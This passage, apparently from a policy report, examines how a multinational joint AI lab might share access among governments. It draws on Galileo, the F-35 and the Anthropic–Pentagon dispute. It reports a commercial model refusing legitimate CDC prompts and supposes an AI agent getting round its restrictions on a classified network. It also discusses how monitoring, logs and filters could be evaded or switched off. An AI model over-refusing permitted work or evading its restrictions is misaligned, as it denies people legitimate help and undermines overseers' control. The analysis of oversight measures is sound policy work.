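Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, comes closest to a working rule of equal access for governments. Besides its open signals, it has an encrypted one for sensitive government work, the Public Regulated Service (PRS). The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 1104/2011/EU* (2011) gives every member state "unlimited and uninterrupted access" to the PRS worldwide. Each state decides which of its people and organisations may use the signal and for what purposes, including security, without a vote by the other states. Member states pay nothing for the service.

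In return, each state that uses the PRS has to run a national authority at its own expense. The authority gets the encryption keys from a central security centre, passes them to users and reports every three years on whether it meets common minimum standards. The Commission can audit its compliance. According to the decision's preamble, the states are jointly responsible because a breach of the security rules could harm other users, and this reasoning would fit a joint lab well. If an authority fails to meet the standards, the Commission recommends changes and allows three months, then informs the Parliament and the member governments and proposes measures. This process is slow and has no automatic cut-off.

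Galileo can support unlimited use because its satellites broadcast, so an additional receiver doesn't weaken the signal for others. Inference compute is limited, so a joint lab could copy Galileo's equal rights and common standards but would still need a formula for dividing the 900 units. Equal rights to Galileo also don't give members the same practical ability to benefit, since states with a space industry can build receivers and win contracts that others can't.

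No crisis has tested the promise either. Wall's *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* reported that the date for declaring the service operational had moved into 2026 because some paperwork was outstanding. Mitchell's *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (2026) reported that the service was still approaching initial operating capability in July 2026.

Britain's departure from the EU tested what happens when a member leaves. Non-members can use the PRS only after signing two agreements with the EU, one on protecting classified information and one on the terms of access. Even then, they may not make the security modules inside the receivers. Britain wanted more. In May 2018 the UK government argued in its *Technical Note* that close British participation served both sides and that access to the security-related elements should be part of negotiations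 on a wider security partnership. Guto Bebb, a junior defence minister, listed Britain's conditions to a UK Parliament committee: unrestricted use of the signal, work for British industry (including on the secure parts), and a full understanding of how the system works.

The Centre for European Reform's *A hitchhiker's guide to Galileo and Brexit* (2018) describes the European Commission's argument that relying on Britain would endanger the integrity of the service and contradict the EU's aim of defending its interests independently, and the reply from British defence experts that merely using the signal wouldn't meet Britain's security needs. *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018) reports that on 13 June 2018 the European Space Agency's member states agreed to go ahead with contracts for which British firms could not bid. Britain gave up on Galileo's Public Regulated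 Service that December because the defence ministry and the National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that using the signals wasn't in Britain's interests if it hadn't been fully involved in their development, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018).

Under the December 2020 agreement, Britain lost access to Galileo's Public Regulated Service (PRS), any part in developing Galileo, and the use of the system for defence or critical national infrastructure, according to Mikalef's *EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*. British phones still use Galileo's open signals.

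The dispute is relevant to a joint lab because Britain could have asked to be an ordinary user but decided that wasn't good enough. An intelligence agency offered hosted access to a model might reach the same conclusion if it couldn't find out what was in the training data or whether someone had built in hidden behaviour. Having the same access as other members wouldn't satisfy it unless it could also learn as much as they could about how the lab made the model.

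Other non-members have accepted less. Norway and Iceland joined the EU's secure government satellite communications programme in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Norway and Iceland officially join EU's GOVSATCOM and Iris2 satellite programmes* (2026). This came almost three years after Norway formally asked to start negotiations in April 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2026/442* (2026). The University of Leicester's *UK EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* recommends that Britain negotiate to regain access to the PRS by accepting EU security oversight in exchange for user rights.

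### The atomic bomb

Wartime cooperation on the atomic bomb ended when the United States, which hosted the project, shut Britain out. Under the Quebec Agreement, which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed in August 1943, the two countries had pooled their work. They agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. A committee in Washington with three American, two British and one Canadian member oversaw the arrangement. Belfield's remark that Britain and Canada had no part in the project's decisions is therefore slightly overstated, although the Americans ran the project from day to day.

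The agreement gave Britain a strong say over the bomb's use but a weaker right to information about it. Scientists on both sides would exchange research fully, but information about designing, building and running the large plants would be shared only under special arrangements approved by the committee. Britain also accepted that the American president would set the terms for any postwar industrial or commercial advantage. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan unless both decided to end it.

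Congress ended wartime atomic cooperation with Britain in 1946. The Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, barred exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also tightly controlled data about weapons and the materials for them. Most legislators didn't know about the secret Quebec Agreement. In 1948 Britain gave up its right to consent to American use of the bomb. It tested its own bomb in 1952, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958.

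The Quebec Agreement's greatest weakness was that it was secret and unratified. A joint lab's founders could avoid this by publishing their treaty and having every member's legislature ratify it. Congress could still override the treaty within the United States by passing a later law, which American courts would generally apply. Britain regained access to American nuclear information largely because it had built a bomb by itself. Members of Forethought's proposed lab would have promised not to train very large models outside it, so a member that lost access would have to break or leave the treaty before it could train its own.

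### The F-35

In the F-35 program, the leading state set the tiers openly. Eight partners joined the United States in developing the jet, at three levels based largely on what they paid. Britain, the only partner at the first level, contributed about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands, at the second, paid about $1 billion and $800 million. Canada, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Turkey, at the third, paid well under $200 million each.

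Top-tier membership of the F-35 programme didn't guarantee Britain the technology it needed to operate and maintain the jets by itself. In 2006 it threatened to pull out unless the United States shared that technology, and it signed up to the next phase only after receiving assurances. Britain made the same kind of demand over Galileo twelve years later, when it again wanted to know how a system worked as well as to use it.

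Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows that a paid share gives little protection. Turkey planned to buy about 100 of the jets, and its firms made more than 900 of the parts. It also bought a Russian air defence system, the S-400, which the United States feared Russia could use to learn how to detect the F-35. In July 2019 the United States announced that Turkey was out of the programme, although it expected to spend at least $500 million on finding other suppliers. The first jets built for Turkey stayed in the United States, where its pilots had been training on them, even though Turkey legally owned some of them.

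A joint lab could face a similar case if a member bought computers from a rival of the other members and ran the lab's model on the same network. The F-35 partners at least had a reason they could explain in public. Without agreed grounds for removal, and a procedure that doesn't leave the decision to the largest member, members would never know which of their other purchases might end their access.

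### Meta's list

AI companies already decide how much access each government gets. Meta's terms for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, forbid military use and espionage, but Meta makes exceptions for some governments. Galvin reports in *Meta to grant EU institutions access to AI model Llama for national security purposes* that Meta first allowed defence and security agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain to use Llama. In 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the European Union.

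The first group is the Five Eyes, the five English-speaking countries that share intelligence, and all five are among the nine founders in Forethought's draft. Three of the other four founders were in the second group. The fourth, the Netherlands, was in neither group as a country. It belongs to NATO and the EU, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether that would cover a purely Dutch operation. So Meta, without a treaty, gave access to nearly the same set of allies, in two stages about a year apart. The governments it added later had no vote on when they got access.

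Meta's tiers depend on users obeying a licence. Shortly before the company announced its first exceptions, Reuters reported that researchers in China had adapted an older version of Llama for their country's military, which Meta couldn't prevent because the weights were public. A joint lab that released its weights would have the same problem, but it could enforce tiers strictly if it kept its models on its own computers.

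### Where the computers stand

An equal split doesn't help a member that can't access its share. If half of the lab's computing were in the United States, as in Forethought's draft, 450 of the 900 units would be there.

The equal split makes the eight smaller founders more dependent on the United States. It entitles them to 800 units in total, but only 450 units are outside the United States, so at least 350 of theirs would have to run in American data centres. Under the split by equity, all 201 of their units could run outside the United States, leaving about 249 for the Americans.

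The other eight members would still be better off with it. If Washington closed its data centres to them, they would have the 450 units abroad, or about 56 each, more than twice the 25 each would get by equity. This assumes they could all use the half of the computers outside America on equal terms. The draft puts that half in "a Founding Member country or countries", so a single founder, say Germany, could host all of it, and the remaining seven would then depend on Germany as well.

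Who owns the computers matters as much as where they are. For example, the US government could still give orders to an American cloud company about its data centre in Tokyo. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to minimise its use of computing that is located in non-member states or belongs to foreign companies. The risks they list are data theft, tampering with a model's behaviour, and loss of access if political relations worsen. RUSI's *Brexit in Space* makes the same point about satellite navigation, where a system's operator can degrade or shut off a signal that others rely on. This was one reason the EU built Galileo.

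A lab could avoid some of this dependence by running each member's share in that member's own country. Training needs large concentrations of chips, but as Abecassis and colleagues note, separate facilities can run a finished model independently. However, the weights would then be stored in nine countries, which would make them easier to steal, and the lab could not be sure of enforcing a halt. As a compromise, the lab could run each member's share at two sites in different countries. No single government could then cut a member off completely, and the lab would still control the machines.

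### Whether unequal access strengthens the case for a vote

Unequal access gives members a reason largely unrelated to safety to want a vote on deployment. If the American agency gets 698 units and the Japanese agency 25, Japanese hospitals bear nearly the same risk from a dangerous model as American ones but get much less of the benefit. A vote would let Japan refuse deployment until the terms improve. This is also the strongest reason for the vote to cover deployment to members' agencies, because a vote that covered only companies and the public would not address the largest gap between members. Getting a model earlier than other members is another form of unequal access, and the vote would be the main obstacle to it.

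Small founders could use their votes to hold up a safe model until they got more computing, and a government with a large share could vote to release an unsafe one because it would gain most from it. Under Forethought's voting rules, each small founder's vote would often be worth buying. A treaty that fixed the formula for allocating computing in advance would remove much of this bargaining and let members vote mainly on whether the model is safe.

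Equal access would still need a vote, because it adds users. If the first member's ten analysts get accounts and every other founder gets the same, ninety analysts in nine agencies would be using an unreleased model on hospital software. That would satisfy the third member but alarm the second, which was already worried about unfinished tests and hoarded flaws. Nine agencies, instead of one, could keep quiet about a flaw that puts patients in countries outside the lab at risk.

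The founders' reasons for a vote would therefore depend on how they divided access. If some members had much more access than others, the vote would partly protect against the strongest members, but it would give little protection unless it covered agency use. With equal access, the vote would mainly protect against the model itself, so members could exempt uses that expose few outsiders, such as searching copies of programs for flaws and reporting every one found.

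## Classified use by security and intelligence agencies

In the hospital example, the analysts use the model on the lab's own computers, and the lab logs every request. An intelligence service would rarely accept that. It keeps its secret files on a classified network, a government computer system that is closed to people without security clearance and usually cut off from the internet. It would be unlikely to send those files to a data centre staffed by engineers from nine countries. To use the joint lab's model on them, the service has to run the model on its classified network.

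### What the lab loses, step by step

Suppose the lab agrees to one such request.

1. The lab hands over the weights, probably through a contractor that already runs computers for the government, and the service's engineers copy them onto the network.
2. An officer types a request. The request and the answer both stay on the network, so the lab can't tell whether the officer is translating an intercepted email or planning a break-in.
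3. The service decides which safeguards to run. Some of a model's caution comes from its training and travels with the weights, unless the service trains it out. Filters and monitoring are separate programs, and the lab can't check from outside whether they are on.
4. Something goes wrong. An agent gets round a restriction, say, and the service's staff stop it. Unless they report the fault, the lab can't correct it in the next model or warn other members whose agencies run the same weights.
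5. Another member asks what is happening. With hosted access, the lab's director could have shown it the logs. Now the director knows no more than the member does, and neither has the clearance to go and look.

Classified use hides a model's faults as well as the requests made to it, and hiding the faults may matter more. Even a scrupulous service would classify its report on an escaping agent, because the report would show which computers the agent had been working on.

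The project that Hastings-Woodhouse designed would rely on technical teams to report early. They would report at regular intervals, whenever the effective computing power behind a model (raw computing adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The thresholds for reporting would be well below those for a halt, to give leaders some warning. But the design assumes that the people watching the model work for the project. On a member's classified network, an intelligence officer would be the first to notice a new capability, and might see it as an advantage worth keeping secret.

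### Claude on American government networks

The most detailed public account of how a company supplies such a model comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. Many of them come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector.

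American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Since March 2025 the defence department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. After Anthropic gives a model to the department or one of its main contractors, it can't see the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. To update a model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests.

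The safeguards also differ from those in the commercial product, which can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The usage policy is also looser. As of January 2026, it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them and can't directly see what the department does.

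A government would want different safeguards because those on commercial models can block its legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because a question about a dangerous germ looks much the same whoever asks it. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An intelligence service would run into such refusals far more often.

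OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, reportedly with a "safety layer". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He runs a competitor and was angry at the time, and outsiders cannot check whether he was right. Members of a joint lab would have the same trouble checking the safeguards on one another's networks.

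### The dispute over two conditions

Anthropic's dispute with the department tested how far a developer can enforce its conditions on a state. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses" before Claude went onto a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law didn't anticipate.

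On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or he might compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security.

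Anthropic refused. Trump then banned its products, and in early March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. One statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and she found no reason to think that Anthropic would. The government had backed away from its claim that the company had a backdoor into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She found that the government had made the designation in retaliation for the company's public criticism, violating its right to free speech. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

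In Washington, a federal appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that it doesn't require malice. In the majority's view, the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access after deployment (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during active operations and cost lives, and the majority found that fear reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this statute also required malicious intent.

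The evidence for that fear was fairly thin. It included Claude's refusals at one agency, apparently a reference to the disease-control episode, which involved the commercial model. Anthropic had since resolved that episode. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, objects that on this reasoning a cloud company might count as a supply-chain risk if it threatened to cut off a customer for not paying its bills.

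The designation that the Washington court upheld was still in force in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and that on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could still end in the same result. Judge Lin's injunction against the other designation remains in place.

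### What a joint lab could expect

Anthropic refused to sign the new terms. It could do little else, because the arrangement gave it no way to learn whether the department had broken the old ones.

An Anthropic executive once asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The record doesn't show what the concern was, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but the Pentagon still cited the question in its case for calling the company a risk. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, reports that the American military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. After an operation like that, a joint lab's director would surely get questions from other members and would have to decide whether to pass them on.

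The dispute also suggests that a state would object to a vote on each secret use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials phone the company in real time to ask for exceptions to its two limits. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain" and gave it as one reason for the designation. A two-thirds vote of nine governments would take much longer than a phone call to one American company.

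Supporters of the department's position have a serious argument. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, that the California judgment gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Trump's objection to making the military obey a company's terms of service is weaker against a joint lab, whose conditions would come from a treaty that the government had signed and its legislature had perhaps ratified. But the military would face the same uncertainty under a treaty's limits as under a company's.

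A joint lab might have more bargaining power than Anthropic. Hegseth could point to other suppliers, but if Forethought's ban on frontier training elsewhere held, an intelligence service that turned down the lab's terms would have no other supplier. American officials wanted Anthropic's models even while punishing the company. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close", and by April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos. However, the United States would hold most of the lab's votes.

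The Washington ruling could affect a joint lab directly, because Forethought would have the lab hire a company to develop its models. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the decision as letting the department treat a supplier's restrictions as a supply-chain risk in themselves. If the members voted to limit military use and an American developer built those limits into the model, the developer might lose its Pentagon contracts. Trained refusals are also the only safeguard sure to reach a classified network with the weights, and the court's majority thought such refusals could interfere with an operation.

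### A vote on a use that nobody else may see

Nine governments can't vote on an intelligence service's proposal to read a foreign defence minister's medical file without dozens of ministers, advisers and clerks learning who the target is, and one of the nine may be the target's ally. If the proposal leaves out the target, the governments are voting on a phrase such as "support for foreign intelligence", which could cover anything from translating newspapers to shutting down a power grid.

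Exempting secret uses from the vote would prevent the leak, but it would also exempt the uses that can do outsiders the most harm. Governments classify work by how sensitive the information is, not how dangerous the use is. An exemption for everything on a classified network would therefore cover an intelligence service's harmless staff rota as well as an attack on a power grid, much as national security exclusions in law do.

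The founders of Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, faced a similar problem in 1957. Their treaty lets joint inspectors check that nuclear material goes to the uses its owners have declared. Article 84 bars inspectors from discriminating according to the material's intended use, but it exempts defence material from inspection while it is "being specially processed for this purpose" and, after processing, while it is in a military establishment under an operational plan.

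Article 84 exempts uranium from inspection only once its special processing starts. Until then, inspectors can keep counting it, even if the government already plans to put it in a warhead. A joint lab could similarly let members examine a model, its test results and its safeguards until a service loads it onto a classified network. Members would then know which model had gone where and when, but would learn nothing about its use, which poses most of the danger.

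The exemption also became broader than its wording. Article 84 concerns inspections and doesn't mention waste, but in 2005 the European Court of Justice held that the Euratom treaty as a whole didn't apply to military uses of nuclear energy. Britain therefore didn't have to give the European Commission information about radioactive waste from a naval training reactor it was dismantling in Greenwich. Founders who want to exempt secret use from the deployment vote should state in the lab's treaty that other duties, such as reporting accidents, still apply.

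### How much the other members would learn

There are at least five ways to give other members some view of classified use, or to manage without that visibility. They can be compared against three possible failures: an intelligence service uses the model to break into another member's ministry, an AI agent gets around its restrictions inside the network, or staff switch off the filters.

| Remedy | Break-in at another member's ministry | Agent gets round its restrictions | Staff switch off the filters |
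|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on categories of use | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Cleared staff from the lab | Seen by the staff, who may not be free to tell | Probably seen | Seen |
| Sealed logs | Shown if the victim notices and the members open the log | Shown if someone has reason to look | Shown once the log is open |
| Totals without content | Not shown | Shown if the service counts it honestly | Perhaps shown by a sudden fall in blocked requests |
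| Ban on classified use | Not shown if the service uses another model | Shown in the lab's own logs, if the use is hosted | Can't happen, because the lab runs the filters |

A vote on categories of use scores worst in the table because it takes place before anything has happened. It is still useful because it settles what counts as a breach, and members can hold it without revealing any secrets. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about autonomous weapons for months without having to describe a single operation. Members could approve translation and the defence of their own networks, ban autonomous weapons, and require a separate vote on attacks against foreign systems. They would learn roughly what each intelligence service hoped to do, but not whether it had stayed within its category. Some categories are also vague, such as "mass" surveillance, since nobody has said how many people a government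 must watch to meet that description.

Someone has to decide these borderline cases. The partners in the International Space Station describe it as a civil station for peaceful purposes. Under Article 9 of their 1998 agreement, the partner that provides an element, such as a laboratory module, "shall determine whether a contemplated use of that element is for peaceful purposes". The United States is entitled to nearly half the use of the European laboratory. Europe still decides whether an American experiment there is peaceful, and the United States decides only about uses of the elements it provides, including its own laboratory.

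For a joint lab, the effect of the Space Station rule would depend on what counts as the element. If the element is the model, the lab provides it and judges the use, but if it is the classified network, the intelligence service's own government provides it and judges its own use. A government could defend either reading, so a treaty that borrowed the rule would have to name the weights as the element. Under an exception in Article 9, a partner can't use its judgement to keep another partner from resources that come from the station's infrastructure, such as power. The equivalent in a joint lab would be a rule that members could object to a use but not cut off another member's share of computing.

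### Cleared staff from the lab

The lab could send a few staff to work on the member's classified network, where they would see whether the filters were on and how the model behaved. But the member would choose whom to clear and would probably accept only its own citizens or those of a close ally, so the person checking an American agency would most likely be American.

Security clearances alone would not let the lab's staff see how agencies use its models. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, but the company still can't see the prompts that classified users send. The treaty would have to give the lab's staff the right to inspect requests and logs, as well as to enter secure buildings.

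Lab staff with access to the network would also need a way to report what they saw. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings that dates from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for a critical message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent concerns, she proposes a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for an anonymous employee. Anonymity would be hard to keep if only three people from the lab had access to the network. CRITIC also carries messages to leaders of the sender's own government, while lab staff would report to a director who might be a foreigner.

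The staff could at least send reports that contain no secrets, such as a monthly statement that the filters were on and the model was the approved version. If they stopped sending the statement, the other members would know that something was wrong.

### Sealed logs

The classified network could instead record every request and answer in an encrypted log that nobody outside the intelligence service reads unless there is an incident. Each day the service would send the lab a fingerprint of the log, a short code that does not reveal the content but would no longer match if anyone edited the log. If the members later opened the log, they could use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it since.

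The log would give members the fullest account of an incident, but only after the harm was done, and only if someone noticed the incident. A ministry may not find out for years that an ally has broken into its computers. The service could run a second copy of the model without a log. And if opening a log took two-thirds of the votes, the United States could block access to its own logs indefinitely. It would be better for an independent panel of judges with security clearance to decide when to open a log, provided that any member with evidence of an attack could apply to it.

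Logs also conflict with a rule of intelligence sharing: the service that produced a piece of information, known as the originator, controls its release to others. The EU included a version of this rule in its 2001 regulation on public access to its institutions' documents. Under Article 9, sensitive documents are "recorded in the register or released only with the consent of the originator", so the originator can keep even a document's existence out of the register.

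A log of an intelligence service's requests would contain material from several originators. If an American officer pasted a French report into the model, the American service would need French consent before showing that part of the log to anyone. The joint lab's founders could agree among themselves in advance that opening a log after an incident didn't count as onward release, but they couldn't consent on behalf of countries outside the lab, whose material would also be in the log.

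In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London overrode the rule by publishing seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told British intelligence about the treatment of a detainee, Binyam Mohamed. The foreign secretary had warned that Washington might share less in future. Three years later Parliament passed a law that stops courts from ordering this kind of disclosure. If a panel opened a member's log against that member's wishes, other intelligence services might likewise demand an end to the logs.

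### Totals without content

Governments would agree to share totals more readily than logs, because totals reveal less. An agency might report how many people used the model each month, how much computing power they used, how many requests the filters blocked and how many incidents its staff recorded. The US government already publishes how many foreign targets it monitors each year under one surveillance law, without naming them. Claude Gov's monitor already gives every prompt a risk score, so a lab could ask for the monthly distribution of those scores and learn whether use was becoming riskier without seeing any prompts.

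But the number of requests is a poor guide to harm from secret work. A hundred thousand requests to translate radio traffic may do less damage than three that find a way into a power company's network. The service would also do its own counting. Totals are most useful for spotting faults in the model, which services have little reason to hide. If blocked requests jumped at several agencies at once, the lab would know that a new version had a problem.

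### A ban on classified use

The members could also keep the joint lab's models off classified networks. CERN, the physics laboratory after which "CERN for AI" is named, has a similar rule. Its 1953 convention provides that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and that it will make its results generally available. Publication suits particle physics because few armies want exclusive access to its results. An AI lab that published its models under the same rule would make them available to every army, including those of non-members.

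Petropoulos and colleagues want their "CERN for AI" to strengthen Europe's security as well as its economy. They base its governance on transparency. Two boards of independent experts would use public feedback to keep the lab's work in line with its goals, but the public can't give feedback on secret uses. Tiers of membership would keep sensitive technology away from less trusted countries, but trusted members still wouldn't know how other trusted members were using it. A ban on classified use would fit this design best, though agencies would have to turn to other suppliers for some of the security benefits.

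A ban on classified use would put members of a near-monopoly like Forethought's at a serious disadvantage, because their intelligence services would be left with older models while a rival outside the treaty might not be. Some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms. Members of a middle-power lab would lose little capability under a ban, but their intelligence services would again depend on the kind of supplier that the lab was meant to replace.

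A ban on loading the model onto secret networks would be easy to get around in small ways. An officer could strip the names from a question and ask it through an ordinary hosted account. The lab would at least have that question in its logs, which Anthropic does not have for classified use of its models.

### Combining the remedies

Sealed logs and a vote on categories would work better together, because the vote would define the breaches a panel could look for when it opened a log. In the meantime, monthly totals would help the lab correct faults, and a staff member with security clearance could confirm that the log was running. No government would have to tell the others about an operation in advance. These measures would probably be enough for an intelligence service that mainly wants the model to translate and sort material it already holds.

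Logs, usage totals and lab staff on site would not be enough against an intelligence service that secretly runs a second copy of the model, because they would not cover that copy. If one hidden misuse of a model could do grave harm in other countries, the founders would have to keep its weights off members' classified networks and let the services use it only on the lab's computers. A service would then have to choose between showing the lab some of its questions and doing without the strongest model.

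## Early access and the incentive to call it something else

The cyber agency in the hospital example asked openly to use the model before the vote. It could instead have requested the same ten accounts for testing how well the model finds software flaws, and the members might never have voted on them. Relabelling means giving a use a name that keeps it outside the deployment vote. The temptation depends on how badly a government wants the model early and how many votes relabelling would avoid.

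### Why a state wants a model first

The plainest motive for early access is defence. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A government that gets such a model two months early can fix flaws in its hospitals' software while they remain open elsewhere.

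Intelligence services also want to know about software flaws so they can exploit them. Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026) cites a person familiar with the thinking of several American intelligence agencies, who said they wanted both to secure code and to find weaknesses in networks. Agencies already stockpile flaws for later use. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, predicted an argument over which flaws to exploit and which to repair, since a flaw in an enemy's network may also exist in one's own.

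Early access matters more to intelligence services than to defenders. Once a flaw in a hospital's software is fixed, it stays fixed however many countries have the model. But a flaw that an intelligence service is exploiting becomes useless to it once another agency finds the flaw and tells the software's maker, so the service gains from every week in which nobody else is looking.

The economic motive is harder to measure. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders access to Mythos Preview, launched with twelve organisations, all American and including Anthropic itself. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. The twelve could secure their products before foreign competitors did, and their staff got practice with the model. Anthropic has published no figures on what this was worth in sales. In a joint lab, contractors that work for a member's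 agencies and also sell security software could gain the same advantage.

Another incentive is the fear that a rival has a similar model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If a rival is six months behind, a two-month wait for a vote uses up a third of the lead. Anthropic sells the model and has an interest in making the matter seem urgent, but its forecast was, if anything, cautious. Three months later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which can also find and exploit unknown flaws by itself.

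### Who got the restricted models of 2026

The companies that held back their strongest models in 2026 had to choose who got access first, and the US government increasingly influenced the choice. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also briefed senior American officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. By June about 200 organisations, including the US government, had access, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*.

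ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join them. After the American order of 12 June made Anthropic turn off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the company told ENISA that it would not get access after all. Some users who already had Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept it. According to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*, the order also kept Australia's security agencies from accessing Mythos, although Australia belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership.

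More than 100 American organisations, including government agencies, were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to a report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). OpenAI made the first, limited release of its own new model only in the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

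In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain's AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, saying it was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but AISI did test Astra before its release. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request, while the British government publicly stressed how closely the two countries were working. A few weeks later the administration reportedly dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

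OpenAI planned a broad release of Astra but kept the model's full cyber functions for a small group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Vetted members of Daybreak, the company's cyber defence programme, got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers complained about the wait, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Astra had already gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safeguards, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra modelini duyurdu! Üst düzey güvenlik açıklarını buluyor*.

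Allied governments had more access by November. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the company had given cyber models to NATO, ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry was using Daybreak. Lori Trahan, a Democratic US congresswoman, made the sharpest complaint about the earlier exclusions, saying the administration shouldn't have withheld Mythos from its Five Eyes partners. David Wroe of the Australian organisation Good Ancestors welcomed her remarks but said he understood why American companies and officials were careful.

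None of these allies had a vote on any of this. In a joint lab they would have one, so it would matter how many of their votes a government could avoid needing.

### What the name is worth in votes

Forethought's draft treaty is the only proposal with enough detail to work this out. The sums below assume that each point of equity a government holds carries one vote, that everyone entitled to vote does, and that the eight smaller founders split their 15 points equally, at about 1.9 each.

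If governments held all the equity, there would be 100 votes. The United States could carry an ordinary decision alone, but it would need another 14.7 votes to reach the two-thirds required for a deployment, nearly all of the 15 that the other founders hold. If an American agency got its ten accounts approved as a test instead, Washington would not have to negotiate for those votes.

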